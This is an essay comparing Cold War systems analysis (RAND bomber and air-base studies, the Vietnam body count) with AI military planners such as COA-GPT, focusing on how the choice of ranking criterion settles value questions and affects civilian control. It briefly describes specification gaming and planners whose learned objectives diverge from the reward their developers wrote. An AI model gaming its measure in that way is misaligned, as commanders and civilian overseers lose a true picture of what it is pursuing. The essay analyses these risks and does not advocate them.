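# Limits of the analogy between Cold War systems analysts and AI military planners

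## Systems analysis, the choice of criterion, and AI planning tools

Systems analysis compares alternative forces, weapons or policies by cost and effectiveness. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed it in the late 1940s to advise the US Air Force, and from 1961 civilian officials in the Pentagon used it to judge what the armed services should buy. Analysts had to rank unlike options, such as a bomber that did more damage and one that brought more crews home. Whoever chose the criterion for the ranking often settled a political question, and few people outside the profession could see this.

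Software has begun to do some of this ranking. An AI planner is any AI system that generates, compares or recommends military plans for people to decide on. The US Air Force has already experimented with such tools. Writers trying to predict what will go wrong often cite the Cold War precedent, but they draw different lessons from it. Some think its lessons apply to any adviser that optimizes, human or machine. Others expect AI advice to shift authority away from civilian leaders, and still others hope software will make the analysts' hidden test explicit. Judging between these views requires knowing how the old studies worked and which parts of them an AI planner copies.

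### The analysts and their clients

The Army Air Forces set up Project RAND inside the Douglas Aircraft Company in December 1945, and in 1948 it became an independent nonprofit corporation. *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) describes RAND's job as telling the Air Force which weapons and techniques to prefer for intercontinental air war. Some of the mathematicians around RAND hoped for a science of warfare that could quantify "military worth." The economist Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division from 1948 to 1961, and his colleague Roland McKean spent much of the 1950s explaining why military worth was so hard to quantify.

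Part of the trouble was that RAND's questions were harder than the ones wartime scientists had faced. Operations researchers in the Second World War asked whether convoys should be large or small, or whether to paint patrol bombers black or white, and they soon learned from combat whether they were right. RAND's analysts recommended aircraft that the Air Force would have to live with for ten or fifteen years, and they had no battles in which to check their advice, so a bad criterion could survive for a long time.

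Robert McNamara brought this style of work to the Pentagon when he became Secretary of Defense in 1961. He made Hitch his comptroller, and Alain Enthoven, another RAND economist, led the staff that became the Office of Systems Analysis. RAND had advised one service about its own equipment, whereas Enthoven's analysts advised the civilian Secretary, who ruled on requests from all the services. Their choice of criterion therefore directly affected disputes among generals, admirals and the Secretary.

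*Systems Analysis and Policy Planning* (Quade and Boucher, 1968), a textbook that grew out of RAND's courses for senior officers and defense civilians, divides a systems analysis into formulating the problem, searching for alternatives, evaluating them and interpreting the results. Analysts needed an objective, a measure of how far each alternative attained it, an estimate of cost, a model that linked each alternative to its results, and a rule for choosing. The model might be a set of equations, a computer simulation or a war game with human players. A careful team also did sensitivity analysis, rerunning the work with different assumptions or weights to see whether the recommendation changed.

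### The criterion problem

A criterion is the test for ranking alternatives, including how it weighs unlike goods and costs. In *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, McKean (1953) says that a decision-maker would ideally project the total welfare, profit or utility under each policy and choose the policy with the highest total. Nobody can do that, so the analyst uses a more accessible measure and hopes that it moves with the real aim. McKean's example is a machinery firm choosing how to deliver parts. The firm wants profit, but its researchers cannot trace how each delivery method affects it. They might instead look for the cheapest way to deliver within 48 hours, a test that leaves out whether the parts arrive in working order.

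The criterion problem is the difficulty of choosing a criterion that fits what the decision-maker ultimately wants. McKean told his audience a joke about it. A motorcycle policeman outside Chicago kept catching the same speeder, who got fed up and had his car rebuilt to do 120 miles an hour. In the next chase, the policeman was closing in when the driver stepped on the accelerator. The policeman saw the gap widen, concluded that his motorcycle had stopped, and got off to see what was wrong. He had been judging his own speed by how his distance from the car changed, which had worked in every earlier chase.

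In *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, Hitch (1953) complained that his fellow analysts mostly "solved" the problem of choosing a criterion by assuming "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind." A payoff function is the formula that scores an outcome. If several sprang to mind, analysts tried them all and compromised, or left the compromise to a commander. Hitch regarded a calculation with the wrong criterion as an answer to the wrong question, and he warned that quantitative methods used this way could be worse than useless to the client.

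Three years later, Hitch (1956) went further in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, a comment at the annual meeting of the Operations Research Society of America. He held that results were far more sensitive to the criterion than to the mathematical model, to which analysts gave so much attention. His evidence was his own experience and one recent study of airport parking lots, so this is only an expert's impression. He also described two ways his colleagues avoided the problem of choosing a criterion. Some had "authorititis" and let the customer choose. Others had "mechanitis". They wrote down every measure they could think of, set their machines to optimize for each in turn, and then either took something like a majority vote or passed all the results to a customer who was now more confused than before.

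Hitch also showed how a sensible-looking criterion can produce absurd results. If an analyst judges convoy escorts by the probability that they keep enemy submarines from getting through the screen, a navy scores best by keeping all its ships in harbor. If that option is ruled out, the criterion favors very dense screens, which means few screens and perhaps too little shipping across the Atlantic. The escorts exist to keep war cargo moving, which the criterion doesn't measure. Hitch advised distrusting any criterion that needs one constraint after another to prevent such results.

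The convoy is a case of suboptimization, which means solving part of a larger problem by a local criterion that may conflict with the larger aim. McKean did not think organizations could avoid it. No government can compare every possible use of its money at once, so each office chooses among the few options in front of it and acquires its own test. One counts licenses granted per dollar, another letters written per typist. An office's efficiency by its own test can rise while the government gets less of what it wants. Costs also spill over, so a delivery department that counts only its own expenses will miss how its trucks help or hurt the rest of the firm. McKean's remedy was for the lower office to adopt the criterion its top executives would adopt if they had to examine that problem themselves.

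He illustrated the difficulty with a military example. Soldiers who buy their clothes from an allowance will look after them, as the Defense Department wants. If they had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from the same allowance, they might economize in ways the department would not want. Quade and Boucher make a related point in their textbook, which opens with the example of a trade-off between ground forces and air support. Near the end, they analyze the same trade-off at three levels: forces for one specific task, forces in one situation, and forces to carry out national policy. A criterion that fits the first level may not fit the third.

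For most work, McKean thought the researcher, rather than an elected or appointed official, "usually must and should" select the criterion, because nobody was going to give him a good one. In some studies he saw a more modest role for the analyst, like that of a consumer magazine that lists the features of three television sets and leaves the buyer to pick. Hitch agreed that analysts should help choose objectives. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), he denied any essential difference between means and ends, and he wanted analysts to help clarify objectives at high levels as well as low ones, without expecting some authority to supply them.

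This is hard to fault as professional advice, since a customer who picks a measure casually does no better than an analyst who does. But it complicates democratic control, because it gives the person with the model a large say in what the model is for. The problem is mild when analyst and client keep probing the higher aims together, as Hitch and McKean both wanted. It is more serious when the client sees only a ranked list, because the analyst has then in effect chosen the measure.

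### Two RAND studies

RAND's bomber study of March 1950, led by Edwin Paxson, shows how much a test can leave out. Paxson's team compared some 400,000 combinations of bomb and bomber to find which would do the most damage in one initial atomic strike on the Soviet Union, given a fixed amount of fissile material and a fixed four-year budget. Watts reports that three ratios decided the ranking: damage for a fixed cost without regard to losses, damage per pound of aircraft lost, and damage per aircrew lost. The first two favored a cheap turboprop of about 107,000 pounds and the third a heavier one of about 170,000, so even within the study the answer depended on whether one counted crews. The single-strike scenario left out the value of bombers that survived and could fly again. It also omitted a limited strike that might persuade Moscow to halt an offensive in Europe, and attacks on Soviet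 nuclear forces instead of industry. The budget assumption was out of date within months, as the Korean War pushed defense spending from a planned $14.3 billion for fiscal 1950 to over $47 billion for 1951. The Air Force rejected the turboprop and went on buying jets. Watts, a retired Air Force officer, thinks it was right and points to the long service of the B-52. But that argument relies on hindsight, and the Air Force had ordered its first jet bombers in 1948, well before Paxson reported. A critique by the Air University staff at the time is more persuasive, because it focused on the missing second and third missions.

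Albert Wohlstetter's 1954 air base study began with the Air Force's question of where to put overseas bomber bases, for which Congress had authorized $1.5 billion in construction money. Wohlstetter and three co-authors compared four ways of operating the bombers: from advanced bases overseas, from intermediate bases further back, from the United States with refueling in the air, and from the United States with refueling on the ground at overseas staging bases. They traced cost and bomber losses to the distances from the bases to the targets, to the best entry points into Soviet defenses, to the source of supply, and to the places from which the enemy could attack. The test that came to matter most was whether enough bombers would survive a surprise atomic attack to strike back. Overseas operating bases were too vulnerable. Air refueling made the bombers safer but was too expensive, since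 stretching the B-47's radius from 1,750 to 5,200 nautical miles multiplied the cost of the system by ten. The study favored ground refueling at staging bases, and the Air Force adopted it. The team took as given the bomber force already on order for 1956 to 1961, and with it the aim of destroying Soviet industry if deterrence failed. It looked for a scheme that would hold up reasonably well across very different wars rather than a sharp optimum.

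Andrew Marshall, a RAND economist who later directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, credited Wohlstetter with staying open to the possibility that his first idea of the right test was wrong. Wohlstetter's group gave some 92 briefings during the study, and the survival test emerged along the way. Computing power does not explain why this second study fared better than Paxson's, which used far more mathematics.

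Paxson and a colleague calculated that an interceptor in a good position would shoot down a bomber 60 percent of the time, whereas the figure from the Second World War was 2 percent. Wartime records could expose this error in the model. But no record could have shown that damage per aircrew was the wrong criterion to maximize, because that depends on what the country wanted from its bombers.

### Two plans and one number

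The RAND economists looked for a general solution to the problem of choosing criteria. In a January 1951 paper, six of them, including Hitch and Marshall, concluded that a truly correct choice of weapons would require a utility function for the whole society, which nobody had or knew how to derive. Watts, who draws on that paper, believes the problem has no general solution, though he allows that this may not be mathematically provable. He argues instead from historical cases. He acknowledges that he did not select them at random, which could introduce bias, but answers that his claim only needs some cases in which the criteria were very different. Hitch and McKean described the difficulty more plainly in their 1960 book on the economics of defense, writing that there is no generally acceptable way to subtract aircraft lost from targets destroyed.

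An invented example shows what happens when somebody does the subtraction anyway. Plan A destroys 90 targets and loses 40 aircraft. Plan B destroys 70 targets and loses 10. Let the score be

score = targets destroyed − w × aircraft lost

where w is the trade-off weight, the number of targets one would give up to save one aircraft. Plan A then scores 90 − 40w and plan B scores 70 − 10w. The two are equal when 20 = 30w, that is, when w = 2/3. Below two-thirds plan A ranks first, and above it plan B does. Put another way, plan A buys 20 more targets for 30 more aircraft, and w says whether that is a good bargain.

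Analysts often choose a test in which no w appears at all. The table assumes that both plans cost the same money.

| Test | Plan A | Plan B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with w = 0.5 | 70 | 65 | A |
| Score with w = 1 | 50 | 60 | B |
| Targets destroyed, losses ignored | 90 | 70 | A |
| Targets destroyed per aircraft lost | 2.25 | 7 | B |
| Fewest losses among plans that destroy at least 80 | 40 lost | fails | A |

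Paxson's first ratio ignored losses, which amounts to setting w at zero. His ratio of damage to aircrews lost reverses the order of these two plans, and, as McKean pointed out in 1964, a ratio doesn't account for scale. In McKean's illustration, one bombing system destroys 10 targets for $1 billion and another destroys 200 for $50 billion. The smaller system destroys more targets per billion dollars, 10 against 4, but might destroy too few to win the war.

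The arithmetic in the table is correct, but a leader can't learn from it what an aircraft is worth. A commander who expects one decisive strike may set w near zero. A defense minister who needs the same aircraft in another region next month will set it much higher. Better intelligence can help both of them without ending their disagreement. If they learned that plan A would lose only 30 aircraft, the value of w at which the preferred plan changes would move from two-thirds to 1, and they would still have to decide whether w should be above or below 1.

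Leaving a factor out of the formula is also a choice to give it zero weight. The formula has no term for civilian deaths or for the risk that the enemy escalates, so neither affects the result, however strongly its readers may feel about them. American officials in the 1960s relied on measures with similar gaps, including enemy body counts in Vietnam and "assured destruction" for nuclear forces.

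### Where the criterion sits in an AI planner

Much of the debate about AI as a military adviser does not specify which type of program is meant. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to this in *Stop Saying "AI"*. They review the systems that people call military AI, from intelligence-processing tools to weapons, logistics software and office aids, and conclude that a critique of one type will not always hold for another. They note that decision support systems date back to the 1970s and at first relied on decision trees built by hand. Developers have since moved toward training on data, and vendors now advertise language models that also write the briefing. For example, the complaint that nobody can inspect the reasoning of "the AI" may be fair to a trained network but false of a decision tree.

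Wood and colleagues sort systems mainly by what militaries use them for. For the criterion problem, it is more useful to sort planners by where the criterion is located, which gives three main kinds.

The oldest kind of AI planning tool is search or scheduling software with a written objective. Such a program might assign 60 aircraft to 100 targets so as to maximize targets destroyed minus w times expected losses, within limits on fuel and crew rest. Because the criterion is written in the code, anyone with access to the program and the skill to follow it can find w, change it and run the program again. This makes it the kind of tool that most resembles a RAND study. Value judgments can still go unnoticed in its constraints and default settings. A rule that no plan may lose more than 20 aircraft gives no weight to the first 20 losses and forbids the twenty-first, however many more targets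 the plan would destroy. A vendor's default setting may also reflect a preference that no commander ever considered.

To train a planner by reinforcement learning, developers run it through a simulated campaign many thousands of times. A reward function turns each outcome into a number, and the training procedure adjusts the planner so that actions leading to high numbers become more likely. The developers could write the reward as one point per target minus w per aircraft, as in the example. After training, however, the planner no longer uses this formula. It runs on a large set of numerical parameters, and no one can find w by reading them. Its learned objective, which is what it in fact pursues or favors, may differ from the reward the developers wrote. A leader who wants a different w will usually need the developers to retrain the system. The simulator's design also reflects judgments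 about what matters. If the simulated town has no civilians, no reward setting can give their deaths any weight.

Language models, which learn from large bodies of text and answer written requests, are the newest of the three kinds. A staff officer might ask for a plan that destroys as many targets as possible while keeping losses acceptable. The word "acceptable" takes the place of w, but the officer has not defined it. The texts the model learned from, the answers its developers rewarded, and any standing instructions the vendor added determine whatever the prompt leaves open. Rewording the same order may change how the plan trades aircraft for targets. Although a civilian can instruct a language model more easily than the other two kinds of tool, its criterion may be the hardest to identify.

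Real products mix these kinds. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the software company Palantir. By Palantir's own account, it combines trained models that pick out objects in images, alerts that users define by explicit rules, and an interface that takes questions in plain English. The people who write the alert rules can inspect them, but the judgment that a shape in an image is a tank comes from a trained model.

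A planning system being designed in South Korea shows how the criterion can be built into several parts of the software at once. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System for Military Operations* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes software to help a commander through the whole planning sequence. A language model extracts the tasks and purpose from a higher headquarters' written order. Other models build a picture of the enemy from images, speech and sensor data. AI then generates several courses of action, which are candidate military plans for a commander or civilian leader, and a simulated war game plays each one against the enemy's most likely plan. In the paper's worked example, a battalion has to secure a hill and a road against roughly three enemy companies.

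Park and colleagues list probability of success, estimated damage and reliability as the measures for choosing among plans, to be considered "comprehensively," but they give no weights. Their account of the final architecture uses a different, simpler criterion, by which the system selects the plan with the highest likelihood of success and assesses its strengths and weaknesses afterward. Under that rule, a plan with an 81 percent chance of success and terrible losses would beat one with an 80 percent chance and light losses. The proposal is a design without test results, so it is evidence of how its designers think about ranking plans but little evidence of what any army has in service. Still, three engineers with close knowledge of military doctrine specified the flow of data in detail but not how to trade one measure against another, much as Hitch would have predicted.

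Training introduces a further criterion. Park and colleagues want to train the war-game model on courses of action that officers selected as best in tactical discussions, together with doctrine and historical combat data. The officers' priorities would then shape the model's estimates without anyone having written them down as objectives. The designers say the system should justify each predicted outcome and show at which phase a plan gains or loses its advantage, and that a human commander should keep the final authority. The commander would learn from such an explanation why plan A loses 40 aircraft, but not why 20 more targets would justify that loss.

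They also limit the system to the operational and tactical levels, excluding strategy because it involves diplomacy and politics. This is a reasonable way to make an engineering task manageable, and it is suboptimization in McKean's sense. His remedy is a local test that top-level executives would themselves adopt. Applying it here would require someone to convey the political aims to the battalion on the hill, and in this design they would have to do so through the text of the order that the language model reads.

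## The view that the old lessons apply to any optimizing adviser

Writers who expect the old mistakes to recur don't need to know much about the software to make their case. Ranking plan A above plan B requires a criterion, and, as the two-plan example showed, better data on targets and losses don't supply one. A neural network and an economist with a slide rule both use some value of w, whether or not anyone has written it down.

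The argument also predicts that whoever chooses the terms in the formula will favor what is easy to measure. It is easier to count burned-out tanks than to measure a village's willingness to hide the enemy, so the formula counts the tanks and gives that willingness a weight of zero. Hitch could tell that his convoy criterion was wrong because it favored keeping the navy in harbor, which any officer would find ridiculous. The same officer might accept a flawed plan that was less obviously ridiculous, and a program that searches thousands of options is likely to find one. AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system scores well on the stated measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose.

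The weakest step is the claim that data cannot supply a criterion, because people's decisions are evidence of their values. A program could study what a defense minister approved in the past, estimate the w behind those choices, much as economists infer preferences from behavior, and apply it to the next plan. But this recovers only what the minister wanted then. When circumstances change, the old w may be wrong, and somebody with authority has to say so. Somebody also has to decide whose past choices the program should learn from. The claim should therefore be narrowed to say that data cannot settle which criterion people should use now, though they can show which one people have used.

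### From the body count to COA-GPT

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian Army, applies the Cold War lesson to COA-GPT, an experimental planner from the US Army Research Laboratory. He starts with McNamara's Pentagon and the Vietnam War. Captured towns and distances covered meant little in that war, so the number of enemy dead became the measure of progress. Units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and it didn't show how determined the Viet Cong were to keep fighting. Gallitelli cites Douglas Kinnard's finding that only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. He sees the same danger in COA-GPT.

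Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, built the planner on OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo without further training. They prompted the model to act as a commander's assistant and gave it excerpts from military doctrine on forms of maneuver, attack and defense. The user then supplied the mission, a terrain description and a list of every known unit with its position. Within seconds the model returned several courses of action, each with a name, a short rationale and one order for every friendly unit. A commander could pick one and ask for changes in plain English. Once the commander approved the final version, the system simulated it repeatedly and reported the results.

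Goecks and Waytowich tested the planner in a modified version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by any of four bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. The enemy mostly waited in fixed positions near the crossings. For each version of the planner, they generated five plans and ran each one ten times.

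They recorded casualties on both sides and a total score. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each that retreated over a bridge. In the terms of the earlier example, w is 1, since losing a friendly unit cancels out destroying an enemy one, whether the unit is infantry, artillery or aviation. A crossing earns as many points as a kill, so a plan that gets twelve units over the river and then loses all twelve scores a net zero for those crossings and losses. The mission was to seize the objective, but the published list of points includes none for seizing it.

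On this score, the text-only version of COA-GPT beat earlier reinforcement learning programs on average, even without human feedback. With feedback, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert who played the scenario in real time. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the expert or the earlier programs. Goecks and Waytowich plausibly suggest that this happened because each unit got a single order at the start, whereas the others could issue new orders throughout the battle. Since COA-GPT destroyed only about as many enemy units as the earlier programs, its lead over them in total score must have come mainly from bridge crossings. An army that gave less weight to crossings, or more to its own losses, might have ranked the planners differently.

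Gallitelli lists what the measures leave out, including damage to civilians, the legitimacy of the force, the will of the enemy and the population, and long-term consequences. A maneuver that encircles the enemy or slips through a gap gets no credit for the fighting it avoids, and the loss of a leader counts the same as any other loss. He also complains that the test has no fog of war, because the planner receives the exact position of every unit. Goecks and Waytowich acknowledged part of this and planned to replace the scripted enemy with one that has its own intentions and strategies.

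However, his comparison with the body count obscures the fact that the language model never received the score, which the system applied only after a human had approved the plan. The prompt instructed the model to explain why each plan was "acceptable," meaning that it "must balance cost and risk with advantage gained," but gave no figures for that balance. So COA-GPT was not maximizing kills or crossings, and the scoring rule cannot be blamed for the heavy losses in its plans. The rule was used to rank the planner against its competitors. It could still affect later plans, because developers tend to keep whichever version scores higher, and a commander who uses the finished product may never hear of the test.

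Gallitelli's proposed "COA-GPT 2.0" would attach confidence estimates and ranges of risk to its plans and revise orders as the battle changed, which would address much of what he says about uncertainty. For example, it might replace "plan A loses 40 aircraft" with "plan A probably loses between 30 and 55." The commander would then know more about the losses but still no more about w. The proposal focuses more on the model than on the criterion, which is the imbalance Hitch complained of, although Gallitelli also wants doctrine that makes commanders responsible for questioning the software's recommendations.

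COA-GPT ran on a language model from November 2023 that newer models have long since overtaken, so its casualty figures are weak evidence of what a planner built today would achieve. Gallitelli also mentions two other programs. Brigades using Project Maven, an American targeting system, reportedly matched the targeting performance of the 2003 Iraq War with 20 soldiers instead of 2,000. A Russian military institute is working on a command system that would generate battle plans and find the best variants for a given situation. The Maven figure measures staff saved, and the description of the Russian project does not define "best". The South Korean design by Park and colleagues is closer to what Gallitelli fears than COA-GPT was, because it uses a simulated war game to help choose the plan and selects for likelihood of success.

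### Cheaper prediction and the demand for judgment

If the criterion has to come from somewhere other than data, the people who set it should become more important as software improves. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) reached this conclusion through economics in *Artificial Intelligence in War*. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing, such as the identity of a vehicle in a photograph or the outcome of an attack. Judgment means specifying the payoff, or worth, of each outcome. In the example of the two plans, prediction supplies the targets and the aircraft losses, and judgment supplies w.

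Machine learning makes prediction cheaper. When a good gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, so cheaper bread increases demand for butter. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect cheaper prediction to raise the value of human judgment in the same way, an argument they repeated in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022).

Adding a third plan to the two-plan example shows how this could happen. Plan C destroys 82 targets and loses 22 aircraft. Plan A is now best if w is below 4/9, plan C if it is between 4/9 and 1, and plan B if it is above 1. With two plans, a minister only had to decide whether w was above or below two-thirds. Now there are two thresholds, and with twenty plans that each trade targets against aircraft differently, there can be as many as nineteen. A small mistake about w may matter less when neighboring plans are so alike, but a minister with no view on w could end up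 with any of the twenty.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation of military tasks with plentiful data and well-defined goals, as in much of logistics. They think people are better suited to strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgments are difficult. They put operational planning in between because it has plenty of data but requires hard judgments, so people have to guide and audit the machine. They also argue that if commanders can specify their judgment in advance, one decision at the top can govern many machines. Otherwise, the judgment falls to whoever is present when the prediction arrives, who may be quite junior.

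*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) extends the argument to institutions. Commercial AI works well where companies share technical standards, collect data consistently and broadly agree on what they want. War occurs when that agreement has broken down. Opponents conceal and deceive, the armed services dispute strategy, and political factions disagree about the aims of the war. Lindsay therefore expects automation to succeed in the most bureaucratic parts of an armed force, such as personnel and supply, and to struggle elsewhere.

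Lindsay's precedent is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's missile defense program. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could specify the software's requirements or test it under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for. Lindsay also lists eight conditions under which machine learning does well and argues that war rarely meets them. One is now out of date. It says a task should not require long chains of reasoning with broad background knowledge, but language models handle such tasks far better than they did in 2023. Another, that a task should have clear goals and measures, is still as hard to meet. Lindsay observes that tactical combat can be treated as a game won by destroying more enemies and preserving more friendly forces, whereas states fight wars to settle political disputes. Goecks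 and Waytowich scored their planner in a way close to that game.

Language models make it harder to separate prediction from judgment. An officer can now ask a model whether saving aircraft matters more than destroying targets, and it will recommend a priority and give reasons. Lindsay classes text generators as prediction machines because they produce text by statistical inference. By that definition, the model has only estimated what somebody might say about priorities, and the judgment remains human. This may be a fair description of the mechanism, but an officer who pastes the answer into the plan has still taken a value of w from the machine.

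The economics also changes when a model can supply a plausible set of priorities for almost nothing, because the model can then substitute for an officer's judgment, at least when the officer is short of time. Cheaper bread raises demand for butter because people eat them together, but cheaper margarine doesn't. People could use the model's priorities even if they are poor, and even though the model has no authority to decide what a country's aircraft are for. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument therefore holds up as a claim about who ought to set the payoffs. Their forecast that people will do more of the judging is less secure, because it depends on whether officers argue with the recommended priorities or accept them. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue from economic theory and don't test that question with an experiment.

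COA-GPT offers a small piece of evidence. Its prompt already left the model to decide what counted as an acceptable balance of cost and advantage. Human feedback could have corrected this, but in the experiment it consisted of two instructions, one telling the aircraft to attack the enemy's aircraft and the other sending a scout to one bridge and the remaining ground units toward the enemy artillery. Neither specified how many losses would be tolerable. The experiment shows that people can revise a plan twice, and improve its score, without specifying what balance is acceptable, though it doesn't show how a real commander would behave, because Goecks and Waytowich had standardized the wording to make the comparison fair.

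### What the Pentagon's analysts said about the body count

Gallitelli's use of Vietnam has a separate problem, because the analysts he associates with the body count were among its critics. Popular accounts often miss this. The Friday Times' *Lessons Of Vietnam* (2022) opens with an old joke in which the incoming Nixon administration feeds all its data on both countries into a Pentagon computer, asks when America will win, and learns that it won in 1964. The article then turns to the limits of systems analysis, which it credits to Jay Forrester of MIT rather than to RAND. Gallitelli tells the same joke with different dates and calls it apocryphal.

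These accounts tend to mix up three activities, any one of which a defense department could do without the other two. The first was budgeting. McNamara's Planning, Programming and Budgeting System organized defense spending by mission, so that officials could see what each purpose cost. The second was systems analysis, which compared ways of carrying out a mission. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can’t Get the Figures Right*, an interview from the mid-1980s, Enthoven gives the example of the B-70 bomber. His office opposed it because it was expensive and vulnerable on the ground, and preferred Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles that could survive a surprise attack. The third was the body count, a report from the field. Units in Vietnam counted enemy dead, and the American command in Saigon wanted to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them.

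Enthoven's office had little to do with running the war. *How much is enough?*, the 1971 account he wrote with his former aide K. Wayne Smith, devotes one of its nine chapters to wartime management. According to Time's *Books* review, the office's technical role kept it out of the major decisions on Vietnam, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff dismissed Enthoven's informal studies. Enthoven and Smith complained that nobody had "insisted on systematic efforts to understand, analyze or interpret the war." They also wrote that their office had produced pilot studies attacking the body count and had found that, even if one accepted the inflated figures, the enemy had enough manpower to fight on for years.

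Documents from the time support the former officials, who have an obvious motive for remembering that they were right. *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972* (Thayer, 1975) reprinted every article from the monthly report on Southeast Asia that the office had circulated in Washington and Saigon. An article from May 1967, "The Strategy of Attrition," examined 56 firefights from the previous year. In 37 of them the enemy had ambushed or attacked American troops, and in seven more he had surprised Americans who were advancing on him. The analysts concluded that the enemy largely controlled his own losses, so he could avoid combat if they became too high, and attrition would fail.

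They could review official after-action reports for only 77 of 186 operations, and the narratives explained well under half of the enemy casualties. A second article, in September 1968, used a different method and reached the same conclusion. It found little or no relationship between the pace of allied operations and deaths on either side, whereas the rate of enemy attacks accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in deaths on both sides. At the loss rates of early 1968, the enemy could continue for at least three more years.

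The office distributed about 350 copies of the report each month, including to officials at the White House and the CIA. Each carried a notice that the report did not necessarily reflect the views of the Secretary of Defense, so readers could see the criticism without changing what they were doing. Enthoven recalled that General William Westmoreland, who commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968, did not think he needed scientific analysis of which operations worked.

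The analysts are still open to the charge that they reduced war to numbers. They judged who held the initiative by who controlled casualty rates, and some of their data came from the same body counts. One official at the Saigon command asked them for "fewer simplistic constructs." The series also covered pacification and population security, so the analysts had not forgotten the war's other aims. In the two articles on attrition, though, they mainly showed that the strategy was failing by its own measure.

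The body count is therefore good evidence that a command can keep using a bad measure while analysts in its own department explain what is wrong with it. Paxson's bomber study is a better case of civilian analysts being misled by their own criterion, for which the body count is poor evidence. Units falsified the count, and even accurate counts measured the wrong thing. StarCraft II records every loss exactly, so falsification is not a concern until a planner depends on reports from real units, but the problem of measuring the wrong thing remains. In 1967 the Pentagon's analysts had asked what would happen if the enemy declined to fight. The COA-GPT test could not address that question because its scripted enemy stayed near the bridges and fired at whatever came within range.

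## The view that AI advice shifts authority away from civilians

Enthoven's analysts could tell the Secretary of Defense that attrition was failing because they worked for him and not for the command in Saigon. Many AI planners belong to the military commands whose operations they support. Writers who worry about civilian control think this difference matters more than any similarity in method. They expect civilians to find it harder to overrule a general who cites a computer's analysis than one who cites only his experience.

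### Who employs the adviser

In the 1950s the RAND analysts also had a military client. Enthoven told American Heritage that the Air Force left them free to reach their own conclusions, and that in return they kept their advice confidential. They didn't talk to the press, the Army or the Navy. In one study, RAND urged the Air Force not to oppose the Navy's Polaris submarine, because it was a good weapon. After 1961 some of the same people worked for McNamara and used RAND's research against the Air Force's B-70 bomber, which surprised the analysts as well as the generals.

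The services defended their requests by appealing to military judgment. Enthoven thought generals were as smart as other professionals but, like doctors, preferred what they had been trained to use. Officers who had spent their careers on bombers wanted a bomber that flew higher, faster and farther, while a new weapon such as Polaris had no senior officer to argue for it. Enthoven's office also gave McNamara its own cost estimates, since a weapon worth buying at $5 billion might be a very bad deal at $40 billion. In the War on the Rocks article *In Defense of Defense Analysis*, RAND analysts John Speed Meyers and Jonathan Wong argue that McNamara was not naive about politics and used the new budgeting system to move power from the services to his own office. They add that Enthoven and Smith thought decisions made purely on military judgment undermined civilian control.

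The best-known AI tools now in use belong to militaries. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps as an early user of the Maven targeting system. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly relied on Maven to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Israel's military used the Gospel and Lavender systems to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) refers to reports that decision-support systems played a central role in American and Israeli operations against Iran.

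These examples mostly concern targeting, so they are weaker evidence about the advice a president hears before going to war. Kahn and colleagues also note that most military decision-support systems are still in development. Central Command answers to a civilian Secretary of Defense, who could demand access to its software. The present arrangement looks more like RAND in the 1950s than like McNamara's Pentagon. The change in 1961 happened because the new Secretary wanted to hire the analysts, and it required no new mathematics.

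### Echevarria's argument

Echevarria (2020), in *The New Unequal Dialogue*, explains how civilians could lose influence without losing any legal power. The title adapts "unequal dialogue," the political scientist Eliot Cohen's term for candid debate between civilian and military leaders in which the civilians have the last word. Cohen favored "active control," in which political leaders question their commanders and redirect them when necessary.

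Echevarria argues that civilians can overrule generals because military advice is a matter of opinion, though often seasoned opinion, and officers disagree. In counterinsurgency, for example, some want to concentrate on the enemy and others on the population. A president who rejects one school's advice can point to experts in the other.

Analytics could take away that freedom. A program can search past wars, exercises and simulations for patterns, and Echevarria thinks it could "move military opinion closer to verifiable fact." He cites research suggesting that persuading civilians to share information about insurgents matters more than merely protecting them, which would change the old dispute between the two schools. The public will come to trust the software if it consistently beats human judgment, even if it has flaws.

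Overruling the military then becomes riskier for politicians. One who rejects the analysis and turns out to be wrong will suffer politically, and Americans already hold their officers in higher regard than their politicians. Echevarria therefore expects civilians to keep final legal authority but defer in practice, because they have little to gain by contradicting the advice. Cohen's active control would give way, without anyone having to disobey an order, to what Cohen called normal control, in which politicians leave operations largely to the military. Echevarria does not trust the military's professional code to prevent this, because officers who believe that science supports them may press their case harder. He cites the "Revolt of the Admirals" of 1949 as one earlier attempt by officers to force a policy on the government.

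He calls the article speculative and does not regard the outcome as plainly bad. He suggests discussing whether the military should have some veto over policy and whether a more equal dialogue might benefit the country.

Echevarria's first example is General Eric Shinseki, the Army chief of staff, who told a Senate committee in 2003 that stabilizing Iraq would take "several hundred thousand soldiers." Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, dismissed the estimate as "wildly off the mark." Echevarria believes they could do so easily because Shinseki was relying on experience, and that analytics would have made his estimate harder to dismiss.

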